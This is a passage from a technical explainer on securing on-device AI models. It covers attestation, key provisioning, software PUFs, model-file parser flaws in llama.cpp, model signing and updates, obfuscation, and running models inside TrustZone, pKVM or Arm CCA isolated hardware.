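| Nonce in the report | 58213 | 41907 | 58213 |
| Measured software | Release 9, approved | Release 9, approved | Release 7, no longer approved |
| Decision | Release the key | Refuse | Refuse until the camera updates |

In the replay, an attacker recorded a genuine report last month, then installed altered software on the camera. The attacker cannot replace the old nonce in that report with the new one, because that would invalidate the signature. The outdated camera sends an accurate report, but its software has a known flaw. A server that checked only signatures would have released the key in all three cases.

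A nonce shows that the camera signed the report recently, but the measurements in it may date from when the camera last started, perhaps weeks ago. Malware that has taken over the kernel since then would not appear in them. Even if the camera measures everything again, its state can change immediately after it signs.

The attestation report also covers only the parts the device measures. Oesch and colleagues warn that a measurement of the main processor gives no information about an attached accelerator. If the accelerator has its own firmware and will handle the weights, it needs its own evidence, which the main processor can collect and include in a combined report.

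Some devices cannot contact a verifier for every request. Birkholz and colleagues describe a passport-like alternative, in which the verifier gives the device a signed result to show to several servers. Reusing the result saves work, but each server needs a limit on how old a result it will accept.

### How mistakes in setup undo the protection

These protections can work as designed and still fail because the maker set them up badly. One simple mistake is to ship a device that accepts a development signing key. Android's build tools use a test key from the project's public source tree unless the maker chooses another. If the device's bootloader accepts that key, anyone can sign an operating system that the device will boot.

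Chips also have debugging connections, such as JTAG, that let engineers stop a processor and inspect its memory. If the maker leaves one open, anyone who opens the case can do the same. Verified boot will not detect this, because the software's signatures remain valid. With DICE, starting in debug mode produces different keys and keeps the device from decrypting its usual files, but only if the start-up code detects the open connection. Apple's design also prevents anyone from reading the fused keys through JTAG.

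A maker that uses one key across a fleet can encrypt the model once and send every customer the same file. Apple's chips each have both a unique key and a group key, and every A15 chip has the same group key. If the camera maker relied on a group key, a buyer who extracted it from one camera could decrypt the model file from any of them. Sharing an attestation key is worse, because the buyer could forge reports for the whole fleet, and the maker could not revoke the key without cutting off every honest customer.

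Fully individual keys raise a privacy concern because a server could use them to track a device. Direct anonymous attestation addresses this by letting a device show that it belongs to a large approved group without identifying itself.

#### Getting the keys into the chip

The factory may be the hardest part to check from outside. If a machine generates keys and copies them into devices, anyone who compromises the machine can copy the keys too. The factory can encrypt the keys on their way to the chip, but then it has to protect the encryption key. Birkholz and colleagues note that factories usually combine cryptography with physical security, which can be as simple as a locked door.

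Generating the key inside the device avoids much of this. Since the A9 chip, Apple has had the Secure Enclave generate its own unique key during manufacturing and write it to the fuses, so neither Apple nor its suppliers can see it. But a dishonest factory could still submit a public key of its own and get a certificate for it, which would give an attacker a certified identity without breaking a chip.

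Google allows three ways to do this, each placing trust somewhere different:

- The maker generates each secret and its certificate in advance, and the factory writes them to the device. The factory does not need the power to issue certificates, but the secret exists outside the chip for a while.
- The chip combines its own randomness with randomness from the factory. No one outside the chip needs to know the result, but the factory issues certificates and could misuse that power.
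- The chip creates its secret in the same way, but the factory only records a hash of the public key. An online service issues the certificate later, so the maker has to protect the list of hashes.

A factory can also accidentally skip the step that gives a device its secret. In Google's profile, such a device uses a string of zeros instead. It still starts and derives keys, but anyone who knows its other inputs can calculate the same keys. The profile therefore requires factories to test that a device's keys do not match those calculated from zeros.

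### Devices already sold without a hardware key

A company with products already in use should first find out what their chips contain. Many phones have suitable hardware that apps don't use, as Blessing and colleagues found for apps that handle sensitive data. An older camera or a simple sensor may have no such hardware, and the maker cannot add a fused secret with a software update.

One alternative is a physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives an identifier from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Most PUFs need special circuits, but software PUFs use parts that a device already has for other purposes. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveys 37 software PUF designs.

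SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, is one example. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 before any program writes to it, and manufacturing differences make many cells favor one value. The pattern is similar each time a chip starts but differs between chips. Ideally, two chips would differ in half their bits, and the start-up SRAM designs in the survey come close, at 43% to 51%.

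Repeated readings from the same chip are rarely identical. At an error rate of 6%, about 15 bits of a 256-bit reading would change each time, and a single wrong bit makes an encryption key useless. Designers can select the most stable cells in advance or use a fuzzy extractor, which stores helper data on the device and uses it to correct the errors. The helper data may reveal part of the key, and Li and Merchant cite only four studies that measured how much it reveals or how much randomness remains.

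| Source of the identifier | Time per reading | Bits that change between readings | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM values at start-up | Milliseconds to seconds | 0% to 10% | Normally readable only at start-up |
| Main memory (DRAM) run with timings that are too short | 3 to 90 milliseconds | 0.03% to 6.4% | Needs precise control of memory timing |
| DRAM left without its regular refresh | 1 to 6 minutes | Hard to compare, since most bits never change | Too slow for loading a model |
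| Flash memory written repeatedly | Minutes | 13% in the one study with a figure | Wears out the memory |
| Processors and other circuits pushed into timing errors | Microseconds | 1% to 33% | Nobody has shown it on an unmodified commercial processor |

These figures come from separate experiments, some reporting averages and others worst cases, so small differences between rows mean little. SRAM looks like the most practical choice for a key needed only at start-up. DRAM with short timings is better for a program that needs its key while running, but many edge devices have closed firmware that does not allow control over those timings.

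A software PUF mainly protects against someone who copies the device's storage. The copied files will not decrypt on another device, because that device produces a different identifier. The protection is much weaker against someone who controls the operating system or firmware, because they may be able to request the identifier as the maker's software does, or record an earlier answer and replay it.

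A software PUF also does not prevent changes to the start-up code. On a camera without verified boot, a buyer could install altered software and use it to obtain the PUF's key. The maker could reasonably claim that the model is safe from someone who reads the flash chip, but not from a buyer with three cameras and 28 days.

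## Packaging, signing and delivering the model

Verified boot does not cover a model that an app downloads later, so the publisher has to prepare the file for other software on the device to check. A release engineer first chooses a file format, then signs the package, decides whether to hide the weights, and plans how to replace the model later. These steps do not depend on a particular chip, so a publisher can use the same process for many kinds of device.

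### Files that run code and files that hold data

A trained model often reaches the release engineer as a pickle file, Python's built-in format for saving objects. The file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects. The instructions can call ordinary Python functions, including ones that delete files or open network connections, so loading a malicious file can run an attacker's code. Phones rarely load pickle files, so the main risk is to the engineer's computer or the build server, which may have access to the company's signing key.

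Data-only formats close this route. A Safetensors file has a header giving the name, type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. A .tflite file also describes operations, but the runtime supplies the code that performs them. A tampered .tflite file can change the model's answers, as DeepPayload's extra branch did, but the format has no operation for reading the user's contacts. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule that a company can enforce in addition to checking signatures, in its guidance *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

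#### Attacking the program that reads the file

A file that contains only data can still exploit a bug in the parser, the code that reads and interprets it. The best-documented recent cases involve GGUF, a format for language models, and llama.cpp, the open-source program that uses it. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes llama.cpp as the engine behind Ollama, LM Studio and hundreds of smaller projects, including Android apps.

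The header of a GGUF file gives the shape of each block of weights, and llama.cpp uses that shape to calculate how much memory the block needs. The calculation uses a 64-bit number, which can count up to 2^64 − 1 before it starts again at zero. If a malicious file describes a block that would take up 2^64 + 4,000,000 bytes, the program calculates 4,000,000, reserves 4 MB, and later writes past the end of that space. The attacker may be able to use those misplaced bytes to take control of the program.

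VulDB's *ggml-org llama.cpp up to 55abc39/up to 55d4206c8 GGUF File Parser ggml_nbytes* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, describes almost exactly this. A crafted file could make the size calculation return about 4 MB when the true size was in exabytes (billions of gigabytes).

Developers have found these mistakes hard to eliminate. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records an integer overflow in the GGUF parser that the project fixed in July 2025. The fix missed parts of the same file. An attacker could bypass the fix and write at least 528 bytes of their own data past the end of the reserved memory, according to *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. In May 2026, oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026) reported several more flaws in the project's C++ and Python parsers, although the severity ratings are the poster's own.

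Tokarev and Itach presented ten llama.cpp flaws at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. Most were outside the file parser. In one they describe in detail, an Android app frees a block of memory when the user leaves the chat screen, while another part of the app is still using it. An attacker who fills that memory with their own data at the right moment can run code with the app's privileges.

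A malicious model file can, however, exploit a related flaw in the same Android code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-70638* (2026) explains that the file can supply a number that makes the app reserve too little memory. The llama.cpp project removed this code in December 2025, but Tokarev and Itach say dozens of other projects had copied it. When the two checked on June 1, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched in llama.cpp, so they published their own patches.

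Signing can keep hostile files away from a parser if the device checks the signature first. Hashing treats a file as a series of bytes, so the device can reject an altered file without parsing it. An app that lets users load any model they find online loses this protection and depends on an up-to-date parser.

### Building and checking a signed package

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation that works with any kind of model file. The signing tool does four things:

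1. It computes a hash of each file in the package.
2. It writes a manifest, which is a list of the files and their hashes, in a standard form.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It puts the manifest, the signature and the signer's public key or certificate into a separate file, such as model.sig.

Signing does not change the model's files. A single signature covers the whole list of file hashes because, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out, separate signatures would let an attacker combine genuine weights from one release with genuine labels from another. Since each file has its own hash, a device that needs only some of the files can check those and skip the rest.

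Suppose the maker of the security camera signs a package containing three files. An attacker then swaps "person" and "animal" in the list of labels, without changing the weights, so that the camera reports a burglar as an animal. The hashes below are made up and much shorter than real ones.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash the camera computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| detector.tflite | 8f31c2 | 8f31c2 | Match |
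| labels.txt | 47ab90 | d1053e | No match |
| settings.json | b96e17 | b96e17 | Match |

The camera first checks the signature on the manifest, which is valid because the attacker has not changed the manifest. It then hashes the three files, finds the mismatch and rejects the whole package.

The attacker could also change the hash of labels.txt in the manifest to d1053e. All three files would then match the manifest, but the signature check would fail. To get around this, the attacker could sign the altered manifest with their own private key and put their own public key in model.sig. The hashes would still match, and the signature would be mathematically valid. The camera can catch this only if it already has a record of whose signature to expect, so it should never accept a key just because it came with the package.

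IBM's *Signature verification* instructs users of its Granite models to name the expected signer in the command that checks the files. Red Hat signed one of these models, deleted its configuration file and ran the check again, and the check failed as it should.

#### Signing with a key or an identity

A publisher can sign every release with one private key, but anyone who steals that key can sign whatever they like until the publisher replaces it. Sigstore, a project that provides free signing services, describes an alternative in *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The person or program releasing the model logs in through an identity provider, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a signing key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.

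Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public log, which lets others check the signature after the certificate has expired. If an insider secretly signs a model in the company's name, the company can detect it, but only if it monitors the log.

An ordinary signing key may be more practical for an offline camera or drone, because checking a Sigstore signature can require access to Sigstore's online services. The maker can build the matching public key into the device's firmware, where verified boot protects it. If the public key is in an app instead, someone who modifies and repackages the app can replace it.

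### What a valid signature does not show

The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A publisher can attach test results to the signed manifest, but the signature shows only that the publisher reported them.

The publisher also has to sign the version it delivers. Quantizing a model produces a new file with a new hash, so the signature on the original doesn't cover it. Many phones then compile a copy of the model for their own chips. The publisher's signature doesn't cover that copy either, so the phone has to protect it some other way or recompile it from the signed file.

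Old models keep their valid signatures, just as old operating-system releases do, so someone who controls the download server can keep sending an old version that misses people in dark clothing. They could also send a different model from the same publisher, such as one meant for counting cars. The operating system's rollback counter does not help with this unless the maker gives the model a counter too.

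#### Signing without enforced checks

A signature also has no effect if nothing checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined this problem in July 2026 in KServe, a platform for running models on data-center servers. These servers differ greatly from a phone, but they also download large models and need a way to verify them.

KServe can deliver a model in an OCI package, the standard format for containers (programs bundled with the files they need to run). A hash identifies the package's exact contents, and security tools can check its signature before the server starts the job. More commonly, though, KServe approves the job first and then downloads loose model files from online storage, so the tools that approved the job never check those files. One newer way of fetching OCI packages has the same gap.

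Some publishers sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model in its main catalog since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. But Kliukovkin found that checking signatures during model downloads was still manual. If an attacker replaces the model files in storage, KServe starts normally and uses the attacker's weights.

Kliukovkin proposed moving the check into the program that downloads the files, because every byte passes through it. That program would have to reject a model with no signature, since an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature file. It would also check the model's name and, where available, its version. A setting that only warns the operator can help during a gradual changeover but provides no protection. The proposal was still under review and did not resolve how to ensure that a signed model is also recent.

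A check at download also misses any change that another program makes to the files between the check and their use. KServe does not repeat the check when only the model server restarts. On an edge device, months can pass between the check and a later use, because the device downloads a model once and may load it thousands of times. OpenSSF recommends checking the signature each time the model is used, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking it just before loading the model into memory.

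#### The cost of checking

Checking a model while it downloads adds almost no time. Kliukovkin measured less than 0.1% extra time on a 37-minute download of 140 GB. Reading the files again afterwards to hash them added 53%. For 14 GB of files, this second read added 7%, or about 13 seconds.

Checking the model at every load is harder. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds. If each weight takes up four bytes, that is about 250 MB per second, compared with roughly 1 GB per second in Kliukovkin's 14 GB test. At those speeds, checking the larger phone version of Gemma 4, which is about 2.5 GB, would take between 2.5 and 10 seconds. Few users would accept such a delay every time they opened an app, though this is only a rough guide because both measurements come from machines much more powerful than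 a phone.

A hash tree, like the one Android uses for its system partition, avoids the single long wait by checking each block as the device reads it. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes blocks in parallel on a graphics processor as the model loads, and was up to 269 times as fast as their version for the main processor. They designed it for servers, however, and the Coalition for Secure AI lists model signing on edge devices as still needing research.

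### Encrypting the weights

Signing leaves the weights readable, but Apple's documentation for Core ML describes a built-in way to encrypt them. The developer creates a key in Xcode, Apple's development software, which encrypts the compiled model when it builds the app. The first time the app loads the model, it needs a network connection to get the key from Apple. The system then stores the key securely and decrypts the model in memory whenever the app loads it.

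On Android, a developer can assemble something similar from separate parts. According to Google's documentation, the Android Keystore lets an app use a key without being able to read it. LiteRT can load a model from memory as well as from a file, so the app can keep the stored file encrypted and decrypt it only when needed. But the developer still has to get the model's key safely to each phone without including it in the app.

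Both approaches stop someone who only unpacks the app, but not someone who copies the decrypted weights from memory.

### Disguising the model

Obfuscation is meant to make the model hard to understand even when an attacker can read it. Huang and colleagues describe several tools that do this, including ModelObfuscator, which renames the model's parts, hides its weights inside custom operations and adds misleading layers and connections. It slowed the model by only about 1%, but increased working memory use by about 20% and added between 3.2 and 59.8 MB to the app. The added size could more than double the download for a small classifier.

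The same research group later found that an attacker could defeat ModelObfuscator by watching the model run. Their next tool, DynaMO, changes the weights of some operations and makes matching changes in others so the errors cancel out. Huang and colleagues report that it reduced weight extraction from 98.76% to 52.52% and used 28.1% more memory. An attacker who gets half the weights may still have a good start on rebuilding the rest.

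As a simplified example of how such changes cancel out, suppose a model multiplies its input by 0.8. The tool replaces this weight with 4 and makes a later operation multiply the result by 0.2. An input of 3 becomes 12 and then 2.4, the same output as the original model's. Someone who sees only the first operation gets the wrong weight, but can recover 0.8 by working out that the two operations belong together and multiplying 4 by 0.2.

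A real tool uses many more numbers and less obvious pairs, but it has to preserve the same relationship. The disguised model must give the same answers as the original, so the device must contain everything needed to calculate them. Huang and colleagues identify this as a basic limit on obfuscation. An attacker may not need the original weights, because the disguised model works just as well in a stolen copy of the app.

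Another tool, CustomDLCoder, removes the model file and turns the model into C or C++ code inside the app, so a search for .tflite files finds nothing. However, Huang and colleagues also describe REDLC, a tool that reconstructs trainable models from programs produced by a different model compiler, so turning a model into code does not reliably hide it. This approach also makes updates harder, because changing the model means changing the app's code.

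#### Tying a model to one app

MMGuard is meant to prevent a stolen model from working outside its original app. It modifies selected layers so that the model produces correct results only with a key, which the app calculates from information about the app's signature and owner. The app also checks the model's hash when it starts and stops if the file has changed. MMGuard therefore addresses both theft and tampering, whereas obfuscation mainly addresses theft.

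In tests described by Huang and colleagues, MMGuard automatically protected 37 of 43 Android apps. Most failures involved models or operations it did not support. Protection added an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's start-up, an increase of 50% to 69%. That delay may be acceptable for an app that starts a model once and then classifies hundreds of images.

MMGuard's weakness is that the app does all this on a phone the attacker may control. MMGuard makes casual reuse harder, but a patient attacker can remove the hash check, or watch the app calculate the key and record the result. Keeping the key or part of the model in a TEE would make these attacks harder, but would require particular hardware.

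### Listing what went into the model

A software bill of materials lists a product's components, which helps a device maker work out which of its products are affected when someone finds a flaw in llama.cpp or a backdoor in a popular pretrained model. For an AI product, the list can also include the training data and the model that the developer started from. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean distinguishes a bill of materials from a model signature, which helps show who released the files and whether they have changed, and from a provenance record, which describes how someone built the model. A publisher can sign all three in the same general format.

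SPDX, an international standard, is a widely used format for these lists. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that investigators could trace a faulty model through its signed records to the dataset or processing step that caused the problem. This works only if the records are complete and accurate. A signature shows who vouched for a list, but the signer may have left something out.

Copied code is especially easy to miss. A search will find an app that includes llama.cpp as a named component, but it may not find one whose developer pasted in the old Android sample. For the security camera, a useful list would give the exact runtime build, the pretrained model, the tool that converted it and the version of each file on the device. The maker also has to record which release each camera received, so that it can find the cameras running a bad model.

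### Updating the model

RFC 9124, a 2022 document from the IETF, sets out the information that a signed update manifest can contain. It deals with firmware for small connected devices, but a maker can use the same approach for models. The OMS manifest lists the files in a package, while an update manifest also tells the device whether it should install them. The camera's manifest might include these entries:

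| Entry | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 43 | Lets the camera refuse an older update |
| Maker and device type | Outdoor camera, second generation | Keeps the model off unsuitable hardware |
| Required software | Firmware 9 or later | Makes sure the runtime can use the model |
| File size and hash | 29 MB, 8f31c2 | Detects an altered or incomplete file |
| Expiry date | March 1, 2027 | Stops the camera from installing an outdated release |

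The expiry date helps protect devices that have been offline for a long time. A drone might leave the factory with release 5 and then spend a year in storage. By then the newest release is 9, but an attacker offers the drone release 7, which has a known flaw. Release 7 has a valid signature and a higher number than 5, so it passes both the signature and sequence number checks. If release 7 has expired, a drone with a reliable clock will still reject it. If the attacker can set the clock back, the drone will accept it.

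#### Releasing to a few devices first

Even a correctly signed update can make a model worse. A staged rollout sends the update to a small part of the fleet first, then to more devices if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage, but a bad model can be hard to notice because it may keep running normally while missing more parcels. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that failures in AI systems are often subtle and may require continuous monitoring.

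Sending an update first to a random sample of devices can hide a failure that affects only one type of hardware. Suppose a maker has sold 200,000 cameras, and 1,000 of them have an older image sensor. A random 1% of the fleet is 2,000 cameras, of which about 10 will have that sensor. If the new model fails completely on those 10, only 0.5% of the test group is affected, and the maker could easily overlook it. The maker would do better to include enough cameras of each hardware type and look at each type's results separately.

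The maker can also include a few test images with known answers. Each camera runs the new model on these images before switching to it, and keeps the old model if the results are too far off. Small differences are normal because accelerators round numbers differently. The camera doesn't have to send the maker any of the household's video, but the test can catch only problems that the chosen images trigger.

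#### Going back to an older model

A maker that discovers a bad model after release will often want to restore the previous one, but rollback protection is designed to block older releases. If the bad release has sequence number 43, the camera will refuse number 42. The maker can instead publish the old weights in a new manifest numbered 44. The camera will accept them as an update and still refuse the original release 42 if an attacker offers it.

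Keeping the previous model on the device makes recovery faster, because the camera needs only a small new manifest rather than another large download. This is easy for a 29 MB classifier, but a phone would need another 2.5 GB of storage to keep a second copy of the larger Gemma 4 model, so its maker may prefer to download the old version again. Rolling back also means restoring the old labels and settings with the old weights. If the app's preprocessing code changed along with the model, the developer has to restore that too, or the older model will receive images in a form it was not trained on.

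## Running the whole model in isolated hardware

Running the whole model inside a TEE protects the decrypted weights that encryption at rest leaves exposed in memory. However, device makers designed their TEEs for small jobs such as managing keys. A whole model needs far more isolated memory than those jobs do, and usually an accelerator.

### TrustZone's two worlds

Arm's TrustZone lets a processor switch between two states, the normal world and the secure world. Android and its apps run in the normal world, while a small separate operating system and its "trusted applications" run in the secure world. A program called the secure monitor, which has the highest privileges on the chip, handles every switch.

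*TZ-LLM* describes the hardware that separates Android from the secure world. One controller can mark eight blocks of memory as secure and prevent Android's kernel from accessing them, whatever privileges the kernel has. It also checks requests from other devices on the chip, many of which can read memory without going through the main processor. Without that check, malware could use an accelerator to copy the weights out. A second controller prevents Android from controlling any device that belongs to the secure world.

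The protection works in only one direction, because code in the secure world can read all of Android's memory. Phone makers therefore restrict what runs there. In *FlexServe*, for example, the program that runs the model needs a signature from the device's maker. An app developer cannot add a trusted application to a customer's phone without the maker's approval.

### Protected virtual machines

A virtual machine is a software-defined computer with its own operating system, and a hypervisor is the program that gives it memory and processor time. An ordinary hypervisor can read everything in its virtual machines. In Android's protected Kernel-based Virtual Machine (pKVM), the Linux kernel still allocates memory to each virtual machine, but a much smaller hypervisor beneath the kernel controls access to that memory.

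*ASGARD*, a paper by Moon, Kim and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025, explains how this works. Android's kernel translates each address a program uses into what it treats as a physical address. The small hypervisor then translates that into the real one, using a table the kernel cannot change. When the hypervisor gives a page of memory (usually 4 KB) to a protected virtual machine, it removes the page from Android's table, so Android can no longer reach it. Similar tables restrict which memory the other devices on the chip can access. Android can still take the page back, but the hypervisor erases it first.

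Because the hypervisor manages memory page by page, a virtual machine can use memory scattered across the chip. It can also run ordinary Linux with the chip maker's existing accelerator driver. But the model's owner has to trust that whole operating system, as well as TrustZone's secure world, which can read the virtual machine's memory.

According to Google's *Android Security*, pKVM is the first software security system for mass-market electronics to achieve SESIP Level 5, a demanding security certification. The certification covers the hypervisor, so a model owner still has to examine whatever runs inside the virtual machine.

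### Arm CCA realms

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), an extension for newer processors, adds two more worlds. One contains realms, which are virtual machines that neither Android nor TrustZone can read. The other, called root, contains only the monitor, which can read everything. The hardware records which world owns each small block of memory and checks every access against that record. A hypervisor in the normal world still allocates memory to realms, but a small program called the Realm Management Monitor prevents it from reading that memory.

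*An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model could reach a realm. The device downloads a public virtual machine image that contains no model, and the hypervisor loads it. Once the realm starts, the hypervisor cannot add anything to it. The realm then sends the model's owner an attestation report covering its initial contents and the firmware beneath it. If the owner accepts the report, the owner sends the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the realm.

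The three designs differ most in whose permission the model's owner needs and how much memory it can get.

| | TrustZone | Protected virtual machine | CCA realm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can load code | The device maker, or a company whose code it signs | Android loads the image. In ASGARD, it starts only if the model's owner signed it and the bootloader is locked | The hypervisor loads the image, and the model's owner checks it by attestation |
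| Memory | Typically 10 to 32 MB, fixed at start-up | As much as the device can spare | As much as the device can spare |
| Accelerator inside the boundary | Not normally | Not by default, but ASGARD adds it | Planned as a later addition |
| What the owner must trust | The chip, the monitor and the secure operating system | The chip, the monitor, TrustZone, the small hypervisor and the system in the virtual machine | The chip, the monitor, the Realm Management Monitor and the system in the realm |

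Realms look like the best of the three for a model owner, but Abdollahi and colleagues had no CCA hardware to test them on. *Aster* (2026), which combines realms with Android's protected virtual machines, still relied on an emulator and a prototype board. A company designing a product in late 2026 will probably have to choose between the other two.

### Fitting a language model into secure memory

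A language model with 3 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 1.5 GB. Abdollahi and colleagues put the secure memory of OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone, at 32 MB, so the weights alone are about 47 times too large to fit.

Even a small classifier can leave too little memory for its input. The security camera's 29 MB model would leave 3 MB for everything else, but a 640 by 640 pixel color image takes up 4.9 MB if the program uses four bytes for each value.

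The device maker can reserve more secure memory at start-up, but other software then loses that memory even when the model is idle. *FlexServe* reports that a OnePlus 12 phone with 16 GB of memory used 8.83 GB immediately after starting. On the team's test board, permanently reserving 8 GB for a model cut a database's speed by 43%. This might be acceptable on a single-purpose camera, but few phone users would tolerate it.

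#### Loading slices and encrypting idle layers

One remedy is to keep the encrypted model in storage and load it one slice at a time. The TEE decrypts the slice, does the arithmetic, erases the weights and loads the next slice. This suits an image classifier, which runs each layer once per image.

A conventional language model, however, uses nearly all its weights for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. Storage on the *TZ-LLM* test board delivered about 2 GB per second, so reading 1.5 GB would take at least 0.75 seconds per token, or at least 15 seconds for a 20-token sentence.

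Keeping the idle layers encrypted in ordinary memory avoids slow reads from storage, but the TEE still has to decrypt each layer before using it. *TZ-LLM* reports that decrypting 8 GB took 0.9 seconds. At that rate, decrypting 1.5 GB would take about 0.17 seconds, which would limit the model to generating at most six tokens per second, before counting the time for arithmetic.

#### Growing secure memory on demand

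*TZ-LLM* and *FlexServe* instead expand the isolated memory until the whole model fits, then release the memory when other software needs it. This is hard because TrustZone requires each secure block to be contiguous, while Android scatters its data across memory. On the *FlexServe* board, with half of its 16 GB in use, clearing a contiguous 8 GB took 6.44 seconds, while an ordinary request for the same amount took 0.56 seconds.

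*TZ-LLM* hides much of that delay by preparing later layers while the model is already working on earlier ones:

1. The secure operating system asks the main kernel for the memory next to its existing secure block. The kernel moves any data there somewhere else.
2. The main kernel reads the encrypted weights for the next layer from storage into the new space, which is still unprotected.
3. The secure operating system extends the protected block to cover the new space and only then decrypts the weights.
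4. The chip runs that layer while the first three steps continue for later layers.
5. After the answer, the secure operating system erases and returns memory as needed, starting with the last layers.

This works because the model uses its layers in a fixed order. Returning the last layers first keeps the secure block contiguous and leaves the early layers in place, so the next request can start immediately.

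*FlexServe* removes the need for contiguous memory by combining TrustZone with the kind of address table that pKVM uses. A small hypervisor hides individual pages from Android and assigns them to a program in the secure world. Allocating 8 GB this way took 0.57 seconds. If Android runs short of memory, it can request pages back. The secure program chooses which to release, starting with model weights because storage already has an encrypted copy. Before releasing pages that hold its record of the conversation, it must encrypt and save their contents.

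*TZ-LLM* rejected such tables because they require a second translation for every address. In its tests, this slowed ordinary programs by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst. *FlexServe* measured a similar average slowdown of 2.46%, but it switches the tables off when nobody has used the model for a while. Switching them back on takes about 3 milliseconds. But *TZ-LLM* points out that a system has to erase the protected memory before switching the tables off, so it must load the weights again for the next request.

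### Bringing the accelerator inside

Computation time is a problem as well as memory. On the *FlexServe* board, a protected 8-billion-weight model needed 30.06 seconds of computation on the main processor to process a 128-token prompt. The unprotected version, using the neural processor, needed 1.94 seconds.

Isolated code needs a driver to use that accelerator. *TZ-LLM* estimates that the standard driver for its Rockchip accelerator, with the parts of Linux it depends on, is over 60,000 lines of code. Moving all of it into the secure world could add many bugs to the most sensitive part of the device. *TZ-LLM* instead leaves the full driver in the main operating system to schedule jobs and manage power, and adds a driver of about 1,000 lines to the TEE to run the model's jobs.

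When the model's turn comes, the small driver blocks the main operating system from the accelerator's controls. It then waits for any ordinary job to finish before letting the accelerator read secure memory. If it opened the memory earlier, a job that malware had already started could copy the weights. The driver also numbers its jobs so that the main operating system cannot repeat them or change their order.

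*FlexServe* reuses the existing driver but runs it in a sandbox while the model uses the accelerator. During that time, the accelerator can access only protected pages. Switching the accelerator into or out of this mode takes 0.21 milliseconds.

ASGARD gives the accelerator directly to a protected virtual machine, where the chip maker's driver runs unmodified. The hypervisor resets the accelerator before anyone else uses it, so no weights remain in it. The original hypervisor had about 12,000 lines of code, and Moon and colleagues added a little over 2,000. They cut the software inside the virtual machine to 17.4 MB, mainly by removing parts of Linux that the model did not need.

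In this arrangement, the virtual machine has to stop and restart when the accelerator reaches an operation it does not support. The accelerator sends an interrupt so the main processor can take over, but Android receives the interrupt first. Moon and colleagues reduced these stops by grouping unsupported operations that do not depend on one another. For one object detector, the number of stops fell from 13 to 2.

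### How much speed the protection costs

Earlier discussions of TEEs often cited slowdowns of up to 50 times for a fully protected model. The recent designs run much closer to normal speed.

| Design | Test hardware | Models | Change compared with an unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASGARD | Rockchip chip, 512 MB for the virtual machine | Six small vision and text models | 1.4% faster to 6.1% slower |
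| CCA study | Arm's simulator, main processor only | Eight models, up to 1.1 billion weights | 17% to 22% more instructions |
| *TZ-LLM* | Orange Pi 5 Plus board, 16 GB of memory | Four language models, 1.1 to 8 billion weights | 5.2% to 28.3% longer to the first token, then 1.3% to 4.9% slower |
| *FlexServe* | NanoPC-T6 board, 16 GB of memory | Language models, 1.7 to 8 billion weights | 0.6% to 6.3% slower after the first token |

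The older figure applies to designs that leave the accelerator outside the isolated hardware. That alone accounts for the roughly 15-fold difference between the *FlexServe* timings above. The accelerator's benefit also depends on the task. In *TZ-LLM*'s tests, it made reading a prompt 12.5 times as fast for the largest model, but writing the answer only 1.3 times as fast. The accelerator can do many of the calculations for reading a prompt at once, whereas the model writes its answer one token at a time.

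Each of the newer figures depends heavily on what it is compared with. *TZ-LLM*'s slowdown of 5.2% to 28.3% is relative to an unprotected model that also loads its weights from storage for each request. Compared with a model already in memory, the slowdown reached 8.5 times. It was 2.5 to 3.7 times in a test with short chat messages, but only 8.1% to 21.2% in two other tests with longer prompts, because the device could load weights while it was computing. A user who often sends short messages could notice a large delay unless the phone has enough memory to keep part of the model loaded.

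*FlexServe* reached the first token about 10 times as fast, on average, as a simple TrustZone design that used only the main processor. It was 2.44 times as fast as a version that used the accelerator and overlapped steps but still relied on contiguous memory. The second comparison is more useful because it isolates the effect of better memory management.

ASGARD's small gain in speed on one model probably occurred because Moon and colleagues changed the order of operations in the protected version, which saved more time than the virtual machine added. Before that change, the worst slowdown among the six models was 33.9%. They tested no large language models.

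The CCA result is the weakest guide to real speed because the simulator counts instructions accurately but does not reproduce effects such as waiting for memory. Abdollahi and colleagues call their results preliminary estimates. The study is more informative about memory requirements. TinyLlama, at 1.17 GB, needed a virtual machine with 2 GB of memory.

Abdollahi and colleagues also measured how much hiding the weights protects the privacy of training data. They tried to determine whether particular images had been in a model's training data, once with access to the weights and once with only the model's answers. Without the weights, their success rate was 8.3 percentage points lower on average. For one classifier it fell only from 91.9% to 85.8%, so isolation left much of the privacy risk in place.

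All three working prototypes used Rockchip chips, whose software the researchers could modify or replace. Even so, the *FlexServe* team had to rely on an outside project that had reverse-engineered the accelerator, because the official software was closed. The *TZ-LLM* team examined an open driver for Qualcomm's accelerators and concluded that they could split the driver in the same way. Moon and colleagues found that resetting the accelerator in Google's Pixel 6 requires going through TrustZone, which would add code and could take longer. Results on popular phones could therefore be quite different.

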